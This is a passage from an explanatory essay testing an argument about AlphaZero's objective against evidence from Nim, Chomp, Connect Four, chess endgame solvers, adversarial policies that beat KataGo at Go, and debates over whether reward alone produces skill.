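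One experiment trained neural networks on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. The networks were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, they soon predicted it almost perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more training, which means the rule had produced a lot of learnable structure. Equally short rules can therefore lead to trivial patterns, apparent noise or rich structure. Chess and Go must be closer to rule 54, because AlphaZero's network learned to predict results and good moves.

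### Nim, Go and Connect Four

People often cite the number of positions in Go first as evidence of its complexity. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives about 1.74 × 10<sup>172</sup> arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every group of stones touches an empty point. According to MathWorld, John Tromp determined the exact number of legal positions on 20 January 2016. It is about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup>, or just over 1% of the total.

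A number this large rules out checking every position, but there could still be a shortcut. Nim has one. In Nim, players take turns to remove any number of objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a rule for perfect play in 1901. Suppose the heaps have 3, 4 and 5 objects. In binary these are:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
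| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The binary sum has a 1 under each column with an odd number of 1s, so here it is 010, or 2. The rule is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the twos column, so the winning move is to reduce that heap to 1. This leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with a binary sum of 0.

The opponent now has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again by finding the leftmost odd column, choosing a heap with a 1 there and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns. The leftmost change turns a 1 into a 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. When no objects are left, every column is even, so the player who keeps making the columns even takes the last object.

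Nim with ten heaps of up to a million objects has about 10<sup>60</sup> positions, but a computer can apply the rule for perfect play to any of them almost instantly. The objective and the rule are both short, although programs trained the way AlphaZero was have had trouble learning perfect play. So a game can have a short objective and a huge number of positions without good play being complex, even in the sense that it takes a lot of computation.

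For chess and Go, there are theorems that limit how good a shortcut could be. They concern boards of n × n squares or points and how the cost of perfect play grows with n. The details depend on the rules about repetition:

| Game on large boards | Repetition rule | Difficulty of finding the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Repetition allowed, no 50-move rule | Exponential time (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) |
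| Go | Japanese rule: no immediate return to the previous position, but longer cycles allowed | Exponential time (Robson, 1983) |
| Go | Superko: no earlier position may return | At least PSPACE-hard (Lichtenstein and Sipser, 1980) |
| Ladders in Go | Either of the two Go rules | PSPACE-complete (Crâşmaru and Tromp, 2000) |

"Exponential time" means that no program can find the winner in every position in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of n. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems also take more than a fixed power of n in time. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early, so even a basic part of Go becomes very hard on large boards. Robson's proof of exponential time does not apply to rules with superko, which AlphaGo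 Zero used.

These theorems don't strictly imply anything about the standard boards, because an 8 × 8 or 19 × 19 board has a fixed size, and perfect play on it takes a fixed amount of computation, however large. They also cover every position, including those that mathematicians build to imitate logical formulas, and ordinary games might be easier. Still, the theorems rule out a fast rule like Bouton's that works on boards of every size for chess, or for Go under the Japanese rule.

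Connect Four is a useful intermediate case because computers have solved it completely. Players drop discs into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, describes an open-source program that finds the result of perfect play for every position. It starts with full boards and works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, drawn if no move does that but at least one leads to a draw, and lost otherwise.

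The program took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced a table of 89.6 gigabytes. The table is far larger than the program, but it contains no information that the program and the rules lack. The same is true of chess endgame tables and the programs that generate them.

The size of the structure that represents all the positions also depends on how the program encodes them. Earlier researchers had used two yes-or-no variables for every cell of the board. Böck used about one, which cut the size by more than a third. An earlier estimate was that solving the game by a related method would take 93 days on a machine with more memory.

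The table saves time. Böck confirmed that the first player can start in the centre and win on the 41st move of the game, counting both sides' moves. The computation took 9.2 seconds with the table and 128 seconds without it. A fairly short program can therefore do without the table in Connect Four if it has a couple of minutes to run, but nobody has a comparable program for chess or Go.

### What researchers found in AlphaZero's network

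A network with tens of megabytes of weights could be a collection of unrelated special cases. Researchers have looked for structure in AlphaZero's chess network by probing it. When the network processes a position, each of its main layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a fact about the position. If it succeeds on positions not used to fit it, the layer contains information about that fact in an easily readable form.

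McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 random human games. They probed for the components of Stockfish 8's hand-made evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and for 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. For most concepts, they fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. They forced most of the weights in each probe towards zero so it could not do much calculation itself, and they compared the results with those from probes of the raw board and probes for random numbers.

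Probes could read many concepts from the network. After 64,000 training steps, the probe for Stockfish's overall score reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its accuracy was very low early in training and didn't begin to rise substantially until after 16,000 steps. Another probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network looks ahead to some extent even without the tree search. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value network's output from human concepts. Early in training, the output depended mainly on the pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

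In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe erred by rating White's position much higher than Stockfish's formula did, White could capture Black's queen. The formula does not need to account for such captures because Stockfish's search can handle them.

Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to read from the network. A successful probe also shows only a correlation. It may be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept, and even if the network does represent the concept, it may not use it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues also point out that a network can't add information to the position it receives. For example, the board already determines whether White can capture the queen. The network's layers work this out and put it in a form that a simple formula can read, much as a search works out perfect play from the rules.

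All these concepts came from humans. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that humans lacked. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play the search preferred with worse lines it had rejected. They looked for a weighted sum of activations, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that was consistently higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. If the plan was to prevent something, they looked for a sum that was consistently lower.

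This gave many candidates, most of which were useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of the network to find AlphaZero's moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's games. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

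Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted 12 to 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards.

The improvement is encouraging, but it comes from very few puzzles, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The new puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. Their comments do suggest some of the ideas were unfamiliar. One grandmaster called a plan to advance a pawn near White's own king "not natural". That player found AlphaZero's move in none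 of the first four puzzles on the concept and in two out of four afterwards.

Teaching the network took much less training than having it discover the knowledge through self-play. The earlier version of the network needed 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play training. This fits the idea that AlphaZero's knowledge is logically deep, since most of the computation goes into finding it.

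Step 2 is therefore true if "complex" means rich in structure and requiring a lot of computation, but false if it means having a long description, because AlphaZero's play adds almost no information to the rules, the training code and the seed. The complexity-of-value thesis is about description length, so the intricacy of Go is not by itself a counterexample. In step 5, "complex optimal behaviour" can only mean behaviour that takes a lot of computation to find.

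## Superhuman play compared with perfect play

Step 3 of the argument is that AlphaZero's play is optimal or close to it. The usual evidence is that no human can match it, but a win shows only which player was better, and both may have made mistakes throughout. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) describes two top programs for the board game Awari that people had assumed were almost perfect. When researchers solved the game, they found that the programs had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

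Handicap matches have the same limitation. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin lost the first game and won the other two, but was not confident he could do so consistently. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". These results give a rough idea of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human, but they don't show how far it is from perfect play, which could be two points or thirty.

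Perfect play differs from winning as often as possible against humans. A perfect player chooses, in every position, a move that keeps the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. In a lost position every move meets that standard, including terrible ones. A perfect player who started two stones behind could therefore play almost anything, and might do worse against Shin than KataGo did.

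Martin Müller's research group at the University of Alberta (2024) holds that nobody can estimate how close the best programs are to perfect play in full games of chess, Go or shogi, because perfect play in the opening and middle game is unknown. Researchers can measure the gap only where exact solvers exist, in smaller games and some endgames.

### What a solver checks

To check a move, one compares the solver's results for the positions before and after it. The move is an error if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

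A program can win every game from the usual starting position and still make errors in other positions. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) call a player who always gets the best result from the start a "champion", and one who finds a best move in any legal position an "expert". In their example from Nim, where the player who takes the last object wins, the game starts with one heap of two objects and 100 heaps of one. The first player should take the whole heap of two. Every later move removes a single object, so the first player wins whichever heaps the players choose. A program that had memorised only this opening move would be a champion, but it might not find the best move with one heap of two and 57 heaps of one.

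If "optimal" has its usual meaning, step 3 needs an expert, meaning a player that finds the best move in any position. AlphaZero's training games all began from the same position, and its matches tested whether it was a champion, meaning a player that beats its opponents.

### Connect Four and Chomp

The most direct test of step 3 is *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026). Kong, Ram and Yu used AlphaZero's method to train programs on two small games, Connect Four and Chomp, and compared the programs' moves with those of exact solvers.

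In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it, along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. On any board with more than one square, the first player can force a win. Suppose the first player takes only the bottom-right square. If that wins, the first player has a winning move. If it doesn't, the second player has a winning reply, but that reply would have removed the bottom-right square anyway, so the first player could have started with it. This proves that a winning first move exists but doesn't identify it, and nobody has found a general rule for playing Chomp perfectly.

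For each game and board size, Kong and colleagues trained three copies of the program and recorded 60 complete games of self-play. They also tested the programs on a few dozen positions reached by random moves. During training, the policy network in a second version of the program learned from the solver's list of best moves as well as from the search.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
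|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AlphaZero: games without an error | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Plain AlphaZero: moves matching the solver | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Plain AlphaZero: matches in random positions | 33 of 56 | 17 of 34 | 14 of 35 |
| With solver's moves: games without an error | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| With solver's moves: moves matching the solver | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| With solver's moves: matches in random positions | 43 of 56 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 35 |

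The Chomp percentages count only positions where the player to move has a winning move, so every mismatch threw away a win. The Connect Four standard is stricter than perfect play because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones. A move that wins more slowly than necessary therefore counts as a mismatch, although AlphaZero's reward does not depend on speed. Kong and colleagues print one plain AlphaZero game of 39 moves, eight of which do not match the solver's. Three of these only hastened a loss or delayed a win. The other five changed the result, including the first move of the game, which turned a won game into a lost one. If that game is typical, the share of moves that preserved the result was higher than 78.5%, but the play was still far from perfect.

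Part of the problem is the training signal. Training labels each position with the game's final result, which depends on later mistakes by both sides. In the Connect Four games, the plain program won from 117 of the 814 positions in which the player to move was theoretically lost. If its training games were similar, about one in seven of its lost positions were labeled as wins. These errors average out only if the later play is good enough.

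Each copy of the program trained on only 7,000 games of Chomp or 14,000 of Connect Four, with 800 simulations per move, whereas AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. More training might have removed many of the errors. The study also didn't establish that these programs were superhuman, and a Connect Four program that opens with a losing move probably isn't. Kong and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the two games and say that their results don't isolate the cause.

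Plain AlphaZero did well on square Chomp boards. In the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 games that Kong and colleagues print, it found a winning move whenever there was one. These games exactly follow a short rule for perfect play on a square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copies in one arm whatever the opponent does in the other.

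The perfect score on the 10 × 11 board gives little support to step 3, because the program learned from the solver's answers as well as from wins and losses. Even with that help, it found a best move in only 29 of the 35 random positions, so it was a champion on that board but not an expert.

### A short rule that self-play does not find

AlphaZero's method also does badly at Nim, even though Nim has a simple winning rule, which is to leave an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. The lack of such a rule therefore may not explain the method's poor results on rectangular boards.

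Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, the six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. Even the largest version has only 645,120 positions, which an ordinary computer can solve in moments. With five heaps, the value network correctly told won positions from lost ones about 90% of the time. With six heaps it was right a little over 60% of the time, and with seven it was close to chance. The policy network also chose moves hardly better than random with seven heaps.

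The program's Elo rating, based on games against its own earlier versions, still rose during training, although with seven heaps it levelled off after about 420 rounds. So a program can keep beating its earlier versions even though its network has learned almost nothing about how to play.

Zhou and Riis attribute neural networks' difficulty with Nim to parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. If 20 lamps are each on or off at random, seeing 19 of them doesn't help someone tell whether an odd number are on, because the last lamp decides the answer. Similarly, hiding part of one Nim heap can make the rest of the position useless for judging who is winning. In Go, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a decent guess. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which has to reduce the error a little. That works well in Go, where a partial grasp of the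 game gives partly correct predictions, but in Nim a partial grasp of the rule may be no better than none.

Two control experiments support this explanation, though neither settles it. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that had a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the tables' accuracy rose to about 80%, and they chose a best move about twice as often as the policy network. The training loop could therefore find much of the right play when it didn't have to generalise between positions. But the table for judging who was winning was no better than the value network.

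In the second control, each player owned some of the heaps and could take objects only from those. The program learned perfect play within ten rounds of training. However, this change removed much more than parity, because the players no longer affected each other and the best strategy was to take one object at a time.

Zhou and Riis say they have not shown Nim to be impossible for AlphaZero's method. They used a network that reads the heaps in order, although order doesn't matter in Nim, and they ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training. Changing the input may also help. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a web page on Riis's later work, reports that a network shown only the current position stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn to restore the balance after the opponent's move. Kong and colleagues tried a version of this idea on rectangular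 Chomp, with the three most recent positions as input, and it did not help.

Nim and square Chomp both have a rule for perfect play that fits in a sentence. Self-play found the square Chomp rule within 7,000 games but missed the Nim rule. So the length of the best strategy is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Logical depth doesn't explain the difficulty either, because the Nim rule isn't deep. Learning seems to depend on whether a player who is partly right wins more often than one who is completely wrong.

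### Endgames in chess and Go

Chess endgame tables allow a similar check on a much stronger program. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on all the non-trivial positions in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, about 20.7 million positions in total. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. They compared a network from early in training with a strong one from 2021, each with and without search. Adding up their counts gives:

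| | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong network | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

This is the best evidence for step 3. Training and search each removed most of the mistakes, and together they left mistakes in only about one in 29,000 positions. With three pieces on the board, the strong network made no mistakes when it used 400 simulations.

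This may not hold for the whole of chess. These are the simplest endgames, and Husna and Müller note that some endgames with five pieces are far beyond even the strongest network with a deep search. Leela may also have benefited from endgame tables, which its developers use to correct the results of some training games.

For Go, Husna and Müller tested KataGo on endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled and the rest divides into separate small fights, so a solver can handle each fight on its own and combine the results. In the 22 hardest puzzles, White can win by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 simulations. In easier positions, taken from later stages of some of the puzzles, the figures were 94% and 98%. KataGo, using 500 simulations per move, then played out the easier positions against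 the solver and kept the win in 90.8% of games.

Step 3 is about optimal play, and in these puzzles KataGo sometimes lost from winning positions with only a few small fights left. Its mistakes often involved long corridors of similar value, where it tended to make a simple capture worth slightly less. Human players would find the puzzles hard too, and half a point rarely matters in an ordinary game.

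### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

The errors described so far are mostly small or come from small programs. Researchers found much larger errors in KataGo by training an opponent specifically to beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a randomly initialised network, which they call an adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The training method was like AlphaZero's, except that the adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Since an untrained adversary would learn little from losing every game, training began against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

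The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

The second adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo seems not to detect the danger to the ring. Its value network typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the ring is captured. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human.

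One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer. Playing online, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and won even after giving it nine stones. A professional with nine extra stones would beat anyone, so KataGo lost from a position that was almost certainly winning. That loss is enough to show, without a solver for the full game, that KataGo's play is not perfect.

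The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played before. This suggests that both programs share the weakness.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings in them. This worked against the original adversary, which soon lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo with only 32 simulations. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

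Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings. New adversaries beat all three defences.

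| Target | Adversary | Simulations per move for the target | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| | | 1 million | 82% |
| | | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
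| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table use rings.

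The defences did make attacks harder to carry out, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack is easy, but defending against new ones is hard. The variations that defeated the hardened versions look minor to humans, who find them all about equally easy to handle.

The weakness may still exist. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing like a hopeless beginner, even when giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a news item in Chinese, reports this without naming a current program or giving game records, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

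### Too little skill, or too few kinds of position

On one reading, these errors are ordinary limits of skill. The program learned to play for a win in every position, and it makes mistakes where the calculation is too hard, as a strong human player would. On another reading, the program learned to play well only in the kinds of positions that came up in training, and whether it plays well in others is a matter of luck.

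Several results favour the second reading. Haque and colleagues found that in the queen-against-rook endgame, the raw network made more errors at the depths with the fewest positions, where depth is roughly the number of moves to a forced checkmate. However, they counted positions in the table, not how often those positions appeared in Leela's training. In Chomp, the solver-assisted program played perfectly in its own games on the 10 × 11 board but not from random positions. In Nim with five heaps, the policy network assigned a probability of 97.9% to the correct first move, but 97.4% to a losing move in a position later in the game.

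Self-play could also explain why the ring attack works. KataGo trains by playing against itself, so it encounters only positions that arise between two players with its habits. If neither side tries to capture a ring, neither learns that rings are in danger. Tseng and colleagues have ruled out the convolutional network as the cause and now consider self-play a likely one. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but a real program plays only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

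Missing positions can't fully explain these failures, however. Plain AlphaZero got the first move of Connect Four wrong, and the Nim program couldn't find a winning first move with seven heaps, even though every training game starts from those positions. During the arms race, 18% of KataGo's training games in each round were against an adversary that used rings, and it still failed against slightly different rings. It had plenty of examples but did not learn the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. The two readings therefore overlap, because failing to generalize beyond the training positions is itself a limit of a program's skill.

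The two readings have different consequences for step 3. If the errors came only from a general lack of strength, they should shrink steadily as programs improve, and step 3 would get closer to true each year. But KataGo was already far stronger than any human and still lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. A more accurate version of step 3 would be that the play is extremely strong against opponents who play more or less normally. That is enough for a weaker form of step 5, with "superhuman" in place of "optimal". Neither reading requires the program to have any goal other than winning, because a value network that gives a 99% chance of victory in a lost position is wrong about who is ahead.

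### Whether more search removes the errors

A defender of step 3 could reply that these are faults of the network, and that AlphaZero combines the network with search, so enough search should remove the errors. This is right in principle, because a search that followed every line to the end of the game would play perfectly.

A modest search is nearly enough for perfect play in chess endgames. In Go, more search helped KataGo against adversaries, but often not by much. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 simulations to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the original adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. With 10 million simulations, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

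AlphaZero's rule for choosing which move to explore explains why a confident mistake can survive so long. Under that rule, a move that the search has never tried has the value Q + c · P · √ΣN, with Q at its starting estimate. The search first tries it when this exceeds the value of the current favourite. If the favourite's average result is higher by d, that takes roughly

ΣN ≈ (d / cP)²

simulations. With d at 0.5, c at 1 and P at 0.001, the search needs about 250,000 simulations to try the move once. If P is ten times smaller, it needs 25 million.

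Zhou and Riis saw something like this in Nim. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap. The search tried it once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4 million. In a position with six heaps, where the network's wrong prediction was less confident, the winning move received 54% of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after 4 million. They also describe a chess position from a game against Stockfish in which Leela had a forced checkmate in five moves. Leela did not find it after more than a million simulations, although an alpha-beta search would find it almost at once.

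More search can make the choice of move worse for a while. Haque and colleagues found a chess position in which the strong network chose the winning move without search. With search, it chose a drawing move until the search had run for more than 2,000 simulations. In Husna and Müller's Go puzzles, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the budget grew towards 102,400 simulations. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move with a small search and switched to a losing one with a larger search. If the value network can't distinguish won positions from lost ones, averaging more of its evaluations doesn't improve the choice of move until the search reaches the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly.

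A search large enough to correct every error would come close to solving the game by brute force. It would play perfectly with almost any network, even an untrained one, so its perfect play would not show what training on wins and losses had produced.

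## When a win-or-lose reward is enough to produce skill

Step 4 of the argument is that the short objective reliably produced AlphaZero's play. This is true if "reliably" only means that repeated runs on the same game succeed. But applying the lesson beyond games requires the broader claim that rewarding only success will usually produce a skilled system, whatever the task, and results from three board games can't establish that.

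### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes the boldest version of the broader claim. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. To minimise its hunger, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. On this view, almost any reward would do if the environment were rich enough. If an agent got +1 for every round pebble it collected, doing this extremely well might require it to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

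"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its leading example. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems with separate objectives, and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all four skills from the results of its games.

*Reward is enough* contains both a hypothesis about successful agents and a conjecture about learning. The hypothesis is about "good" agents, defined as those that do well at maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms nobody has discovered yet. This makes it close to true by definition. If collecting the most pebbles takes a knowledge of tides, then whatever collects the most pebbles knows about tides. Step 4 needs the conjecture, which is that powerful learning agents in complex environments will in practice acquire the abilities that maximising reward requires. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about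 how much experience this would take, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim is so vague it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. His complaint about the hypothesis is fair, but the conjecture is testable.

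Another objection is to using a single number as the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) and the related journal article *Scalar reward is not enough* argue for rewards with several components. Suppose a kitchen robot's reward adds up cleanliness and the safety of the children, with safety weighted ten times as heavily. A large enough gain in cleanliness will still outweigh some danger to a child. Silver and colleagues point out that one number can represent many trade-offs, but someone has to choose which one. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where only winning counts.

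The hypothesis also relies on rich environments to demand many abilities, but richness can make learning harder because random actions are less likely to succeed. A beginner at Go will win some games against another beginner by moving at random, but no beginner will found a pebble company by acting at random in the real world.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, restated the idea for a field that language models had come to dominate. They argue that a system rewarded by human judges can't discover strategies that the judges don't appreciate. They propose rewarding measured consequences instead, such as exam results for a tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning did not progress from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

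Silver and Sutton's proposed solution is a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal and changes in response to the user's feedback. For example, "Improve my fitness" might become some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which observations should become rewards or which should win when two conflict. The proposal also gives up much of what made AlphaZero's objective striking, because even if the user's request is short, a network that turns it into a sensible reward has to contain a lot of information about people. Silver and Sutton think users could correct a bad reward as they went along, but say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

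### What board games provide

Chess, shogi and Go meet four conditions that many other tasks do not.

**Every game ends with a score that the learner can affect.** Even random play in chess sometimes ends in checkmate, so the reward is informative from the start. The games are also fairly short. A game of Go lasts a few hundred moves at most in ordinary play, so credit for a win is spread over a limited number of decisions.

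**Self-play supplies an opponent of matching strength.** The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so results stay hard to predict, which makes them more informative. If each side wins half the time, every result carries one bit of information. If the learner wins one game in 1,000, the average result carries about 0.011 bits, and the learner would need nearly 90 games to get as much information as from one even game.

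**The simulator is exact and fast.** Two people playing nonstop, at one hour per game, would need about 5,000 years to play the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero trained on. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, no matter how good the AI that designed it.

The games are two-player and zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so perfect play has a single value. Suppose such a game had two solutions, A and B, in which White's results were v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>B</sub>. White's strategy from A guarantees at least v<sub>A</sub> against anyone, and Black's strategy from B holds anyone to at most v<sub>B</sub>. Playing these strategies against each other shows that v<sub>A</sub> ≤ v<sub>B</sub>. Pairing White's strategy from B with Black's from A gives v<sub>B</sub> ≤ v<sub>A</sub>, so the two values are equal.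 A program that reached perfect play alone could therefore play an unfamiliar opponent without agreeing on anything in advance.

This last condition still holds in games with hidden information, as long as "result" means the average result. That fits with the success of self-play in poker and Stratego, which Silver and Sutton list alongside its success in chess and Go.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is 100 points for a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down another ladder, get past a rolling skull and climb up to the key. A fall or a touch of the skull costs a life. If this took 20 correct choices in a row and a random player had a one-in-three chance at each, the player would get the key about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

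DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, but it averaged zero points on Montezuma's Revenge in the results published in *Nature* in 2015. A professional games tester averaged about 4,400. The objective, "maximise the score", was as short as in the games DQN played well, but a program that never gets a reward can't learn which actions lead to one.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI solved the problem by changing the learner, adding a bonus for unfamiliar screens. A network with fixed random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, which is large for screens unlike those the second network has seen. The program averaged about 8,150 points, well above the human average. With the same amount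 of play but no bonus, it averaged about 2,500, so a great deal of play can get the program past the first key without the bonus, but not nearly as far as with it.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, used a more direct method. It kept an archive of places it had reached, returned to one by restoring a saved state of the game, and explored from there. It then trained a network to reproduce the best routes reliably. It averaged more than 43,000 points without any special knowledge of the game. Go-Explore made up for the missing reward by relying more heavily on another of the conditions, a simulator, which it needed to restore saved states.

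Silver and colleagues anticipated cases like this, where a reward signal might contain too little information. They reply that an agent can use other signals from its experience to help it maximise reward. Montezuma's Revenge supports this, since the final aim was still the score. But a programmer had to supply the preference for novelty, and the short objective did not produce the skill without it.

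### Longer games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. It is zero-sum and its simulator is exact, but a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions OG 2–0 in April 2019, made roughly 20,000 moves per game. If the only reward had come at the end, it would have been very hard to tell which of those moves mattered.

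OpenAI therefore wrote a longer reward by hand. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 5 points for winning and a penalty of 1 for a hero's death. Each unit of gold added 0.006, with further amounts for experience, health, towers and other things. Killing an enemy hero subtracted 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already brought so much reward that the program might have learned to favor kills too heavily. The designers drew on a lot of knowledge of the game to make adjustments like this.

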